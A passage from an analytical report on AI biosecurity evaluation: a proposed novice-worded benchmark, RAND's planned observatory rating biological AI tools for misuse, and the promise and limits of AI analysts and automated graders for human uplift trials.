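If a 2026 model nearly always picks correctly on the benchmark, the prediction would be that novices using it get further with the DNA task than novices did in 2025. A later trial could test this. If the prediction failed, evaluators would know to stop treating the benchmark as a warning sign. The benchmark questions need to be in novices' own words because questions in experts' technical language may make models look more useful to beginners than they are.

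Such a benchmark would become too easy as models improved, as many others have. It would also cover only the steps that a computer can score, which excludes most of the work done by hand.

### A continuously updated index

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 specialized biological software tools for possible misuse. They rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, assessments like this are mostly static, and no global body tracks the tools as they spread.

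The observatory, which RAND Europe is developing, would update the ratings continuously. Automated web searches would eventually look for new tools in near-real time. A language model trained for the field would read each tool's technical description and suggest a preliminary priority, and experts would review the tools that seemed to matter. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted governments would get more detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers rate their own tools, and stresses that it will not be a safety certificate.

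Officials currently lack even a reliable list of tools, and an index of this kind is the quickest of the remedies at finding new ones. It is quick because it relies on descriptions instead of tests, so a tool may be rated too low if its developer describes it modestly or leaves out what it can do with viruses. Nearly half of the 57 tools in the first index were rated red or amber. If new tools follow the same pattern, experts will have to look closely at about half of them, and automation would shorten the search for tools far more than their assessment.

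The observatory covers biological tools, not chatbots, but the same idea would work for chatbots. A public page could list each major model beside the most recent human trial, the models used in that trial and the date its data collection ended. The page would cost very little, and it might have stopped RAND's own newsletter from applying a summer 2023 result to "today's" models.

### AI analysts

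RAND CAST is also developing what it calls AI analysts, to do its research "at machine speed and scale." They could help with some of the work in a human trial, such as reviewing chat logs. In 2023 the researchers read every conversation between the mock attackers and the models, and Active Site collected chat logs from 77 people, some of whom used very large amounts of text. An AI model could sort these logs in a day and flag the passages that matter for people to read.

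Grading the plans is riskier to automate. An AI grader might come from the same developer as the model under test, or share its blind spots, and would then miss errors that a biologist would catch. Persaud and colleagues had not established the accuracy of their automated grader for laboratory instructions when they published. Faster analysis also doesn't speed up recruiting or shorten the days that some cells take to grow.

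RAND could test such a grader on its fifteen attack plans from 2023, which its experts have already scored. Only the scores are public. A grader that had never seen the plans could score them in an afternoon, and RAND could compare the grader's ranking with the experts'. Fifteen plans would be too few to prove that a grader is reliable, but enough to identify a bad one before a new study depended on it.
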